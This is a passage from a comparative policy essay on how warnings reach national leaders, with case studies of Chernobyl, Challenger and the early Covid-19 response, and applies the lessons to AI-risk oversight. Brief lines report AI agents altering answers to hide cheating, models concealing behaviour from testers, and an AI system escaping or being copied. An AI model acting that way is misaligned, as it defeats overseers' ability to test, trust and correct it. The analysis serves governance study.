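The Union of Concerned Scientists counts "attacks on science", which its *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology* (2026) describes as political interference in federal science. It recorded 98 in George W. Bush's eight years, 19 under Obama and 206 in Trump's first term. These counts include only cases that somebody noticed, and an advocacy group decided which ones qualified.

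Newer surveys point to more fear, but their samples are no better. In August 2025 the government cancelled its annual survey of federal employees, and the Partnership for Public Service, a nonpartisan non-profit, ran a replacement that November and December. Of the 11,083 people whose answers it used, only 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without reprisal. Those respondents were about 0.5% of the federal workforce, which Eos puts at 2.08 million in *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. According to the Partnership's *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology*, the survey was open to all permanent career staff, and the answers were weighted to resemble the workforce. The Partnership warns against comparing the results with those of the old official survey.

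The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) went to tens of thousands of members of scientific societies, inside and outside government. Almost 1,000 replied, and respondents described censorship and a chilling effect on speech. A survey by CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University, has a stronger sample, which the centre describes as nationally representative, but it covers only university scientists. In that survey, 55% reported editing keywords in their research proposals.

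This evidence can't be compared with the Chinese percentages to decide which system distorts more, but it does show that people in a pluralist state also trim what they write. American scientists could at least tell an outside group about the trimming, whereas Pan and Chen had to rely on a leak.

### What carries over to AI

Chinese officials have a personal interest in most of the figures in these studies. In the internal scoring documents that Pan and Chen examined, GDP growth was worth 10 of 350 points and "clean government" was worth 30. No government yet grades its officials on the danger from AI.

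Distortion might be smaller where officials have no target to meet, since Martinez's gap grows with the incentive to exaggerate. An official with no stake in an AI system might pass on a warning about it as readily as the propaganda department passed on complaints about student safety.

But grading also made officials write the complaints down. About half of the areas in which the party assesses propaganda departments concern monitoring public opinion and reporting it upward. Without those assessments, there would probably have been no list of 1,412 complaints to filter. If no official has to keep a list of AI dangers, a warning can disappear without anyone suppressing it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2022 that American public health agencies similarly had no procedures defining political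 interference or explaining how staff should report it.

Officials who have no performance targets for AI still have other targets that can distort what they report. A mayor who needs growth and has spent years courting an AI company has a reason to keep quiet about its dangerous model, even if no one assesses him on AI risk. Such officials will most likely falsify less and omit more, and omission is worse for a leader than falsification.

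AI also has no equivalent of the satellite. The nearest candidate is an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. It can compare its own test results with what the developer told the government. But it could lose its independence, as the air monitors did, and AI models, unlike dust, can hide what they are doing from the people testing them. The AI agents that Bengio described to the Security Council had altered their answers to hide their cheating.

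A government that wanted to start grading officials could reward them for the number of problems they find, so that a low danger score earns them nothing. The propaganda department's score already depended partly on how many complaints it collected, but it still held back complaints about its own leaders. Control over the reporting official's career probably matters more. China puts a few services, including customs and the railways, under "vertical management", so their officials answer to the same service one level up instead of the local party leader. AI inspectors under this system would have less to fear from a mayor with a favourite company, but they would still have to worry about whoever runs the inspectorate and what that person has promised the national leader.

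## Chernobyl and Challenger: design faults known below and not at the top

A Chinese city could under-report its dust for years without causing a disaster on any one day, but a fault in a machine can stay out of reports for years and then kill people within seconds. This happened twice in 1986. On 28 January the American space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. On 26 April a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. Two workers died that night and 28 more people within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Estimates of the later deaths differ enormously.

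Specialists had described both faults in writing before the accidents. The people who went ahead with the reactor test and the shuttle launch either did not know about the faults or believed they were under control.

### How the shutdown button could raise the power

The fullest record of the Chernobyl fault is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the group of safety advisers who wrote it for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which had read the designers' letters and test reports. Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl, so his commission may have leaned towards blaming the designers.

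In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators slow this chain reaction by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK, in which graphite kept the reaction going and water carried the heat away. The water also absorbed some neutrons, and the graphite far fewer. When the water boiled into steam, less of it was left to absorb neutrons, so the power could rise and boil still more water. Other effects kept this in check in normal running, but not at low power with most of the control rods out.

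The rods also had a flaw. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out, so the bottom of the core at first lost an absorber instead of gaining one. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so this lasted about three seconds. A rod that was already well inside the core did not have this effect.

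On the night of the accident, the crew were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. To keep the reactor running at low power, they had raised nearly all of its 211 control rods. The operating rules required them to shut down if the rods left in the core fell to the equivalent of 15, and a later calculation put the figure at 8. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the alarms for runaway power went off.

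Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA advisers thought the rods were probably a decisive factor, and they also blamed the crew for changing the test plan on the spot when the reactor did not respond as expected.

### Ten years of letters

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in the first RBMK reactor, at Leningrad, and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. Specialists at the Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the reactor's science, evidently suspected the design, because in May 1976 they called for a faster shutdown system to counter the effect of steam. Ten years later, Chernobyl's control rods still took 18 seconds to insert. After the Chernobyl accident, engineers fitted a system that took 2.5 seconds.

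The people who ran the other RBMK reactors did not learn the real cause of the Leningrad accident. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director since 1970, admitted this to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. The Soviet Politburo's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986) records him explaining that the plant did not know "something similar had happened at the Leningrad station".

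In November and December 1983, engineers starting up new reactors measured the rod effect directly at Ignalina, in Soviet Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth unit, which later exploded. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown might speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. On 2 February 1984 the institute that had designed the reactor wrote to tell every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of fully raised rods to 150.

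The limit never entered the operating rules, and the rods stayed as they were. Shteynberg's commission thought the proposed limit was too weak, since it would have let the reactor run with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core.

This warning left the laboratory in writing and reached the plants, but the operators still believed that the 15-rod rule was there to keep the power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that the shutdown button might fail if they broke the rule. The commission gave several reasons. Many specialists assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, and the designers had apparently never calculated how bad the result could be. Explaining the rule properly would also have meant admitting that the designers were relying on operators to do a job that Soviet regulations gave to automatic equipment.

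Economic concerns also played a part. According to the design documents, an RBMK station supplied so much of its local grid that the emergency system should usually lower the power gradually instead of cutting it off.

Chernobyl differs from Tullock's model, in which information is lost step by step on its way up, because the bad news hardly went upward at all. It passed between a designer, a scientific overseer and a ministry that all had a stake in the reactor. The state nuclear regulator was only three years old, had grown out of a unit of that ministry, and had little independence.

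Soviet leaders heard other warnings about Chernobyl, though not this one. In February 1979 the KGB (1979), chaired by Yuri Andropov, told the party's Central Committee that builders of the second unit had left pillars up to 150 millimetres out of line and buried damaged waterproofing. The committee filed the report away, and three years later Andropov became leader. Also in 1979, the RBMK's chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, argued in the party journal *Kommunist* against building so many reactors near cities. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986) records Mikhail Gorbachev, by then the leader, complaining that "they gagged Academician Dollezhal". The officials in charge had thought his warnings exaggerated.

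### What Moscow heard after the explosion

The first reports were falsely reassuring. Bryukhanov told the Central Committee's secretary for heavy industry, Vladimir Dolgikh, that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged, according to a diary reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). Later that day, with 34 people in hospital, a deputy energy minister sent the Central Committee an urgent report, *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Makukhin, 1986). He wrote that the explosion had come after the reactor shut down, that staff were cooling the core, and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the town.

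The leadership's information improved once senior officials visited the site. A government commission under Boris Shcherbina found the situation far worse than reported and had the town of Pripyat evacuated on 27 April. Even so, Dolgikh told the Politburo on 28 April that staff had followed the regulations and that specialists suspected a hydrogen explosion, according to *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (Soviet Politburo, 1986). The next day he called the situation catastrophic and the reactor "practically destroyed", according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986). The leadership had taken three days to get an accurate account of the damage, even though the building had visibly blown apart.

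Bryukhanov may have been as much mistaken as dishonest, since he thought the reactor's safety system was very reliable. The reporting of the radiation readings is harder to excuse. The *Pravda* journalist Vladimir Gubarev wrote to the Central Committee that the situation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, and that local authorities would do nothing without orders from Moscow.

The leaders learned about the design faults on 3 July, less than ten weeks after the explosion. Shcherbina's commission named the crew's mistakes as the main cause, but he told the Soviet Politburo that RBMK reactors were potentially dangerous and that inserting the control rods could add to the power surge. Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, said the weakness had been widely known among specialists for 15 years. Soviet power reactors had gone through 1,042 emergency shutdowns in five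 years, 104 of them at Chernobyl. When a Politburo member asked whether anyone had drawn together the lessons of earlier failures, Shcherbina replied that ministries had discussed every event but nobody had summed them up.

### The booster seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was built in sections, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to hold in the hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint and opened a small gap. The rubber had a fraction of a second to spring back and fill it, and rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

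President Reagan appointed a commission under the former secretary of state William Rogers to investigate. Its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a failed joint in the right-hand booster. Tests in 1977 had shown the joint opening under pressure when it should have closed. The commission found that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not accept what early tests implied, and that NASA did not accept its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable.

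From December 1982 NASA listed the seal as a part with no back-up, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 hot gas damaged both rings in one joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama, responded by placing a formal constraint on later launches, but then waived it for six flights in a row.

NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. Contractors certified their parts, project managers like Mulloy checked them, and the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, passed the result to Jesse Moore at headquarters. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the seal problem in several inches of review papers, although Mulloy testified that he had told everyone.

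NASA headquarters did know that the shuttle's seals were eroding, though. In August 1985 Thiokol had briefed officials there on the damage, and the commission judged that briefing detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. But headquarters had not heard that the engineers now wanted to stop the Challenger launch.

### The night of 27 January

At 2 p.m. on the day before the launch, managers learned that the temperature at the Florida site would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −5°C) for some 11 hours. They discussed whether the drains and emergency showers would freeze, but no one brought up the seals.

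Half an hour later, at Thiokol's plant in Utah, engineer Robert Ebeling heard the forecast and called his colleagues together. The coldest joints on any previous shuttle flight had been at 53°F, and that flight had leaked more soot past a seal than any other. By 5:45 the engineers were on the telephone to Marshall, arguing for a delay. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, thought Aldrich should hear about it. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, did not take the call as a recommendation to delay. He mentioned the engineers' concerns to Marshall's director but did not suggest telling anyone higher.

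At 8:45 the Thiokol engineers presented their charts and advised against launching below 53°F. The Marshall managers pushed back hard, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. The charts had a weakness, since another flight had leaked at 75°F. Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line and took about half an hour. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that no one was listening. A senior manager told the vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers, came back on the line and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah did.

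When asked, Reinartz confirmed that he had decided not to take the objection to Aldrich. He and Mulloy explained that the issue belonged at their level and that Thiokol had settled it. This was a reasonable reading of the rules, under which each level certified its conclusion to the next, and Thiokol's conclusion was now to launch. No form required Thiokol to say whether its engineers had agreed, or whether it had opposed the launch an hour earlier.

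The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched Challenger if they had known all the facts. This judgement is hypothetical but plausible, because the same officials had called off the previous day's launch over a crosswind.

### How damage came to look normal

Most writers accepted the commission's verdict that bad communication was to blame. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, describes how journalists and academics relied on the commission's evidence and mostly added analysis that confirmed it.

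The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found few broken rules and no one who knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. When a flight first came back with an eroded ring, the engineers were surprised. They analysed the damage, worked out how much more the ring could take, and flew again. The next ring's erosion was within the range they now expected, and each safe landing seemed to confirm the analysis. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people who repeatedly see something depart from its design without disaster come to treat the departure as normal. On her account, the Thiokol engineers had helped build that confidence over several years, which is partly why they found it so hard to undo in one evening.

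Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex systems, objected that power was a better explanation than her cultural one. Thiokol's managers wanted to keep a large customer, NASA wanted to keep its schedule, and both could overrule the engineers.

The evidence supports each account for a different period. Managers at Marshall do seem to have believed that the seals had a safety margin, so Vaughan explains well why a part with no back-up flew for years with known damage. She explains the half-hour discussion off the line less well, because by then the engineers had stopped treating the risk as normal. They were overruled because others had the authority to decide.

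Much the same drift happened at Chernobyl. On the morning before the accident, the crew ran the reactor for hours with fewer than the required 15 rods, without harm. They had attempted versions of the turbine test in 1982, 1984 and 1985. Bryukhanov told the Soviet Politburo that none of the plant's many earlier failures had given any sign of an accident like this one.

### What secrecy changed

| | Chernobyl | Challenger |
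|---|---|---|
| How long specialists had known | About 10 years for the effect of steam, over 2 for the rods | About 8 years |
| What stopped the warning | The designers and their ministry never turned it into rules or new rods | Managers reversed the advice and kept the dispute at their own level |
| Who did not know | The operators, the plant's director and the Politburo | The officials who approved the launch, and the crew |
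| When the leadership learned of the fault | Within 10 weeks | Within weeks |
| When the public learned of it | Steam effect after 4 months, rods in 1987, full account in 1991–92 | After 12 days, with a full report in just over 4 months |

The Soviet and American records before the accidents look surprisingly similar for such different states. In both countries, specialists measured the fault, wrote blunt letters and proposed repairs, and an organisation that had vouched for the machine kept using it. American journalists were free to report the fault in the seals, but nobody had told them about it. Boisjoly had warned his managers in July 1985 that a failure could kill people, and his memo stayed inside the company.

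Soviet secrecy did make some difference before the disaster. Officials gave a false cause for the Leningrad accident, whereas people at Thiokol and Marshall knew why the rings were burning. Ebeling could therefore see the danger from a weather forecast alone, and within hours on 27 January he had managers in three states arguing about it by telephone. The crew in Chernobyl's control room could not have started such an argument because they did not know about the design fault. The American warning was one telephone call away from someone who could have stopped the launch.

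The difference was much larger afterwards. On the day Challenger was lost, the chairman of the House Committee on Science and Technology promised that the committee would hold its own inquiry. The Rogers Commission began its hearings on 6 February, and three days later the *New York Times* published NASA documents about the seals. NASA's managers volunteered little information. McDonald spoke up from the back of a closed session to tell the commission that Thiokol had initially advised against the launch. Thiokol then moved him out of his job, but reinstated him after members of Congress protested. By the end of February he and Boisjoly had testified in public.

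The Soviet leaders were less united behind secrecy than their reputation suggests. On 28 April Gorbachev told the Politburo that "we must not delay" a public statement, and several members agreed. The statement was a few sentences on the evening news, after Swedish scientists had already detected the fallout. Gorbachev did not address the nation until 14 May, in a speech that RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, has preserved. In July, about two weeks after the Politburo had heard about the rods, the state news agency blamed the accident on a series of "gross breaches" by the station's workers, as the NZPA-Reuter dispatch *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* reported. A court later sentenced Bryukhanov and two of his engineers to ten years in prison, but no court tried the designers.

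In August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the accident. They conceded the steam effect, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but left out the rod effect. The IAEA advisers later admitted that they had found the account plausible and had not looked for another. Western specialists also had reason to accept it. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the industry was anxious to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home, and human error was a convenient explanation. Western analysts nevertheless worked out the rod effect from the published data, and Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987.

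Hiding the fault from the public did little to delay the repairs. Within six weeks of the explosion the Soviet authorities had a plan to keep more rods in the core and to stop operators from raising them all the way. The secrecy mostly harmed people living under the fallout. On 8 May the health ministry raised the permitted radiation dose tenfold, according to secret records that Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of parliament, copied in December 1991 and published the following year.

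Gorbachev was also loosening censorship at the time, and Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, sees evidence of this in the unusually open quarrels at the July meeting. The Leningrad accident is a better guide to how the Soviet state treated a nuclear accident when it could choose whether to disclose it. No foreign detector revealed that accident, and a Soviet commission did not challenge the faulty-tube explanation until 1991.

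## Wuhan and Washington: the same virus in two systems

Chernobyl and Challenger involved different machines, so it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between them came from the political systems. Covid-19 allows a closer comparison because the Chinese and American governments faced the same virus within weeks of each other. On 30 December 2019, disease-control officials in both countries seem to have learned of it from the same leak. The comparison is imperfect because China faced the virus first and the Americans could watch what happened there.

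### SARS and the system it left behind

China had already had a smaller version of this crisis. SARS, a lung disease caused by a related coronavirus, broke out in the southern province of Guangdong in late 2002. The government took more than two months to report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) and to its own people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. In early April 2003 the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 patients in a single military hospital. He wrote to two television stations, which did not use his letter, and *Time* magazine then published it. On 20 April the party dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

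The government then tried to build a route for warnings that would not depend on a retired surgeon and a foreign magazine. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang, 2026) describes a web-based system in which doctors could enter a case of infectious disease and the national Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) could see it directly, within hours. The system was meant to stop city and provincial officials from withholding bad news. In July 2019 the National Health Commission, the country's top medical authority, held an exercise simulating the arrival of a new coronavirus. China CDC's director, Gao Fu, had said that spring that he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen again.

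### Wuhan, 27 December to 23 January

The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service, documents the Associated Press obtained and described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), and the official Chinese account, the State Council Information Office's *Fighting Covid-19* (2020).

| Date | China |
|---|---|
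| 27 December | Zhang Jixian, a Wuhan doctor, reports three members of one family with unexplained pneumonia |
| 30 December | The city health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak within minutes |
| 31 December | The city alerts the National Health Commission and announces 27 cases |
| 1 January | Police announce that they have dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors" |
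| 3 January | Police reprimand the doctor Li Wenliang, and the National Health Commission restricts samples and publication |
| 7 January | Xi Jinping gives his first instructions, by his own later account |
| 11 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case abroad |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission privately tells the provinces to prepare for a pandemic |
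| 20 January | Xi and a leading epidemiologist, Zhong Nanshan, warn the public |
| 23 January | The authorities close off Wuhan |

Doctors recognised the danger quickly. Zhang Jixian reasoned that three people in one family were unlikely to fall ill together unless the disease was infectious. On the day she reported the cases, a genetics company told another Wuhan hospital that one of the hospital's patients had a new coronavirus.

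Three days later Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that mistakenly identified SARS. She circled the word in red and sent a picture to colleagues and a former classmate. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, passed it to his own classmates and told them there were seven confirmed SARS cases. Although the virus was not SARS, he was right that doctors needed to protect themselves from it. The police seized on the error and made him sign a letter saying he had "severely disturbed social order". Ai's superiors told her not to discuss the outbreak even with her husband. Li caught the virus and died on 7 February, aged 33.

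The orders on samples had a better excuse. Commission officials later explained that they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown germ and to have four state laboratories check one another's results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), which carried a second Associated Press investigation. That is a reason to control samples, but it hardly justifies forbidding scientists to publish. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome by 2 January, and the rest of the world had to wait until 11 January, when Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai published its own version without waiting for the authorities. The next day Shanghai's health commission closed his laboratory for "rectification". (Even these dates are contested. Official timelines have China CDC decoding the genome on 7 January,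 while a paper by its own staff puts it on 3 January.)

### Why the bypass failed

In the interview *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024), Yang calls it "truly shocking" that nobody used the direct reporting system for the first cases. He says the computer network ran straight from hospitals to Beijing, but each local disease-control centre answered to the health commission of its own city or province. A hospital that entered a strange pneumonia would therefore have told Beijing something its own bosses had not yet decided to admit.

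Those bosses had reasons to wait. Wuhan had just hosted the Military World Games and wanted investment. The city's annual political congress met from 6 to 10 January and the province's from 12 to 17 January. The city health commission published no updates during the first meeting and reported no new infections during the second, then announced four new cases after it ended. Internal bulletins seen by the Associated Press show that China CDC registered no new cases between 5 and 17 January. It is unclear whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them.

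Expert judgement failed too. Most of the early patients had some link to the Huanan seafood market, so investigators assumed that people were catching the virus from animals there, and a patient generally had to have a link to the market to count as a suspected case. Some experts also worried that a looser definition would bring in more tests than they could handle in the middle of the flu season. The definition made the theory very hard to disprove, because it usually excluded patients with no link to the market, whose cases would have been evidence that people were infecting each other. Zhang Jixian's family of three had no link to it. Beijing sent two teams of specialists, who relied on local data and missed the spread between people. The leader of the first told a Hong Kong newspaper on 6 January that there was "absolutely no chance" of the virus spreading widely over the new year holiday.

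In Shenzhen, hundreds of miles away, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung found the virus in six members of one family on 12 January and said he had told disease-control offices at every level. His report didn't appear in the national figures either. Since fear of Wuhan's party leaders can't explain that omission, a likelier cause is the strict rule for confirming a case, which required sending a sample to Beijing for sequencing even after a positive test.

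Yang's *Wuhan* (2024), the fullest study of these weeks, argues that punishment and the ban on releasing research produced an "organized silence". This argument is persuasive for the hospitals but less so for the experts from Beijing, some of whom seem simply to have been wrong.

### When Xi knew

On 3 February Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, that he had "set requirements for disease prevention and control" at its meeting on 7 January. The party published the speech soon afterwards, and Qiushi's *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020) is the English version. Press reports on the January meeting at the time did not mention the outbreak, and nobody outside the leadership has seen the requirements.

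Xi may have said this to look in command from the start. If he was telling the truth, he knew about the outbreak for 13 days before he warned the public, which makes it harder to put all the blame on Wuhan. But he may have heard only a mild account of it. Yang thinks that the national experts, who had too little local information, had concluded that the outbreak was limited, and that this is why Xi went ahead with a state visit to Myanmar on 17 January.

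Xi had certainly heard something about the outbreak by 14 January. Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference that day to pass on instructions from Xi and from the premier and a vice-premier. The memo of the meeting does not record the instructions. Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS, warned that it might be spreading between people, and told every province to prepare for a pandemic. The case in Thailand had alarmed Beijing more than Wuhan's own patients had. The official account describes the teleconference only as a discussion of "great uncertainty" and the need for more research.

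For the next six days the government prepared privately while reassuring the public. It sent health officials 63 pages of instructions with a warning not to post them online. On 15 January a senior China CDC official told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. The same day, he took charge of a group planning for the highest level of emergency. On 18 January more than 40,000 Wuhan households held a traditional new year banquet.

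Some specialists defend the delay. Ray Yip, who once ran the American CDC's office in China, said that the government was "doing the right thing" even if it was not saying it. Benjamin Cowling, a Hong Kong epidemiologist, pointed out that an early false alarm would have damaged health officials' credibility. That concern was fair in the first days of January but much weaker after the 14th, when officials were reassuring the public while preparing for a serious outbreak.

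### Washington, 30 December to 16 March

| Date | United States |
|---|---|
| 30 December | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learns of the outbreak from a public report |
| 3 January | The CDC's director speaks to Gao Fu and briefs the health secretary, Alex Azar |
| 18 January | Azar tells President Trump about the outbreak by telephone |
| 21 January | The CDC confirms the first American case |
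| 23 January | Intelligence officials brief Trump in person |
| 31 January | Trump bars most foreigners who have recently been in China |
| 7 February | Trump tells the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus is deadly |
| 25 February | Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warns the public to expect severe disruption |
| 16 March | Trump announces the first nationwide measures to slow the spread |

The warning reached the White House, but there is dispute about when the president learned of it and how alarming it sounded. According to CNN's *Trump claims intelligence officials did not raise coronavirus until late January* (2020), Trump's written daily intelligence brief covered the outbreak as early as 3 January, but he seldom read it. Trump said he was first briefed on 23 January and that the virus had sounded "of no real import". The office of the director of national intelligence confirmed the date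 and said briefers had told him the virus did not appear that deadly.

The *Washington Post* reported that the daily briefs had mentioned the virus more than a dozen times in January and February. According to NPR's *Trump Received Intelligence Briefings On Coronavirus Twice In January* (2020), the same office answered that "the detail of this is not true" and declined to say which detail. ABC News reported secret warnings from as early as November. That looks doubtful, because *Historically Unprepared* (2022) found that the health, defence and homeland security departments all first learned of the virus from public reports. The Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote that report after an investigation of almost two years.

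By late January the warnings were much blunter. Matthew Pottinger, the deputity national security adviser, had spoken to scientists in China, who told him that about half of the cases had no symptoms and that he should compare the outbreak to the 1918 influenza pandemic, not to SARS in 2003. Senate staff found that this information went directly to Trump. On 29 January Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, wrote a memo warning that the virus could kill half a million Americans, and a second memo in February raised that figure to a million or more. KFF Health News' *As Early As November, Intelligence Reports Warned Of A Potential Cataclysmic Event* (2020) noted that Trump denied having seen the January memo.

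Trump did respond by restricting travel from China, but for the next six weeks his policy was still to keep the virus out at the border, and officials kept telling the public that the risk was low. Part of the trouble was that the government did not know how far the virus had spread at home. The CDC's test kits were faulty and its rules on whom to test were narrow, so by 29 February it had tested fewer than 1,200 people, when tens of thousands of Americans had probably caught the virus.

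American officials also softened bad news as they passed it up to their superiors, much as Chinese officials do. In mid-February the health department found "no known immediate problems" with medical supplies, although pharmacies were already short of masks. Anne Schuchat, who later led the CDC's response, told the Senate committee's staff that senior officials had an "avoid bad news bias".

Messonnier, who ran the CDC's work on respiratory diseases, told reporters on 25 February that the question was no longer whether the virus would spread in the United States but when. To control the message, the White House then required its approval for every CDC telephone briefing and press request. This delayed health guidance, but her warning had already reached the public. In Wuhan, Li Wenliang had written to a private group of classmates, and the police had called him in within four days.

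### What the Woodward recordings add

Trump's interviews with Woodward suggest that he believed at least some of the warnings he heard, contrary to the usual account. On 7 February he told Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than even a severe flu. In public, he said on 26 February that the country's 15 cases would soon be close to zero, and on 9 March he was still comparing the virus to the flu. On 19 March he told Woodward, "I wanted to always play it down," explaining that he did not want to cause a panic.

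Trump apparently believed the experts about how dangerous the disease was to those who caught it. He may still have believed that few Americans would catch it, which would explain why he relied on closing the border. The recordings don't establish whether he did, but they show that a leader can accept the alarming part of a warning and still discard the part that calls for a decision. In the strict sense of recognition, Trump had recognised a threat at the airports by 31 January, but he recognised an epidemic at home only in March.

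The recordings also show a limit of a free press. Woodward kept them for his book *Rage*, and the public did not hear them until September 2020.

### The delays in days

Both timelines have the same three steps. Where it is disputed when the leader heard, the table gives both versions.

| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First report to national health leaders | 4 days (27 to 31 December) | 4 days (30 December to 3 January) |
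| Health leaders to the national leader | 7 days by Xi's account, or 14 if he first heard on 14 January | 15 days to Azar's call, or 20 to the intelligence briefing |
| National leader to drastic measures | 16 or 9 days (to 23 January) | 58 or 53 days (to 16 March) |
| Total | 27 days | 77 days |

The delay before anyone in China made a report is a separate problem. The official date for the first patient's symptoms is 8 December, but doctors writing in *The Lancet* gave 1 December, and a Hong Kong newspaper, citing government data, gave 17 November. The wait before Zhang Jixian's report was therefore 19, 26 or 40 days, depending on the date used.

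The American total starts from a report about another country. Counted from the first confirmed American case, it is 55 days, still twice as long as China took. The final steps also differed greatly in strength. On 16 March Trump issued advice covering 15 days, whereas the Chinese authorities stopped some 11 million people from leaving Wuhan. American governors and mayors could also act without Trump, and a few had begun closing schools the week before.

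The figures roughly fit the idea that warnings stall before they reach the leader in centralised states and afterwards in pluralist ones. In the United States, 69% to 75% of the delay came after the president had heard. In China, the equivalent share was 59% if Xi heard on 7 January and 33% if he heard on 14 January. The result for China therefore depends on when Xi heard, which only the party's archives can confirm.

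### Whether fast action makes up for slow reporting

Once Xi had spoken in public, China moved faster than the United States ever did. The authorities closed Wuhan within three days, and within nine days every mainland province had declared its highest level of health emergency. From 24 January the government sent 42,600 medical workers to Wuhan and the surrounding province. Within about two months new domestic cases had fallen to single figures a day.

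China had counted 4,634 Covid-19 deaths by 31 May 2020. The United States had counted more than 67,000 by 3 May, and passed a million by 2022. China certainly missed some deaths (Wuhan raised its count by half in April 2020), but far too few to close the gap. In 2020 China, which reported the outbreak badly but acted forcefully, kept its population much safer than the United States, which heard the warning but hesitated.

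The delay still allowed many more infections. According to China CDC's later reconstruction, the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, doubling roughly every four days. At that rate, cases grew about threefold during the six days of public silence after the teleconference and about tenfold in the 13 days after Xi's claimed instructions. This agrees with a study cited by the Associated Press, which found that warning the public a week earlier could have cut cases by up to two-thirds.

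China could limit the damage at home because a lockdown works on a large outbreak as well as a small one. Other countries had no such remedy. The virus had reached Thailand by 13 January, and the first known American patient flew in from Wuhan two days later. The WHO praised China's openness in public while its officials complained in private that they were getting information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Beijing maintains that it was open throughout, a position the National Health Commission (2025) repeated five years later.

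Growth in rail travel had also shortened the time in which a late report could still be useful. About 68,000 people left Wuhan by train on the first day of the new year rush in 2003, compared with 270,000 in 2020, according to *Politics of China's COVID-19 Crisis Management* (2020). SARS had taken months to reach 26 provinces, while the number of provinces with confirmed cases of the new virus rose from four to 30 in four days. Fast action makes up for slow reporting only if the harm is still reversible when the leader hears of it and can be stopped within the leader's own borders. The harm from an AI system that has escaped or been copied might meet neither condition.

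### Stuck with the policy

The centralised power that let China close Wuhan in 2020 also made it hard to drop zero-Covid, the policy of stamping out every outbreak. Xi had personally endorsed the policy, and officials who let cases rise risked their jobs. Zero-Covid made sense before there were vaccines, but by 2022 they were available, and the Omicron variant spread so easily that ever harsher lockdowns were failing to stop it. When the WHO's director-general said in May that the policy was not sustainable, Chinese censors removed his remarks from social media.

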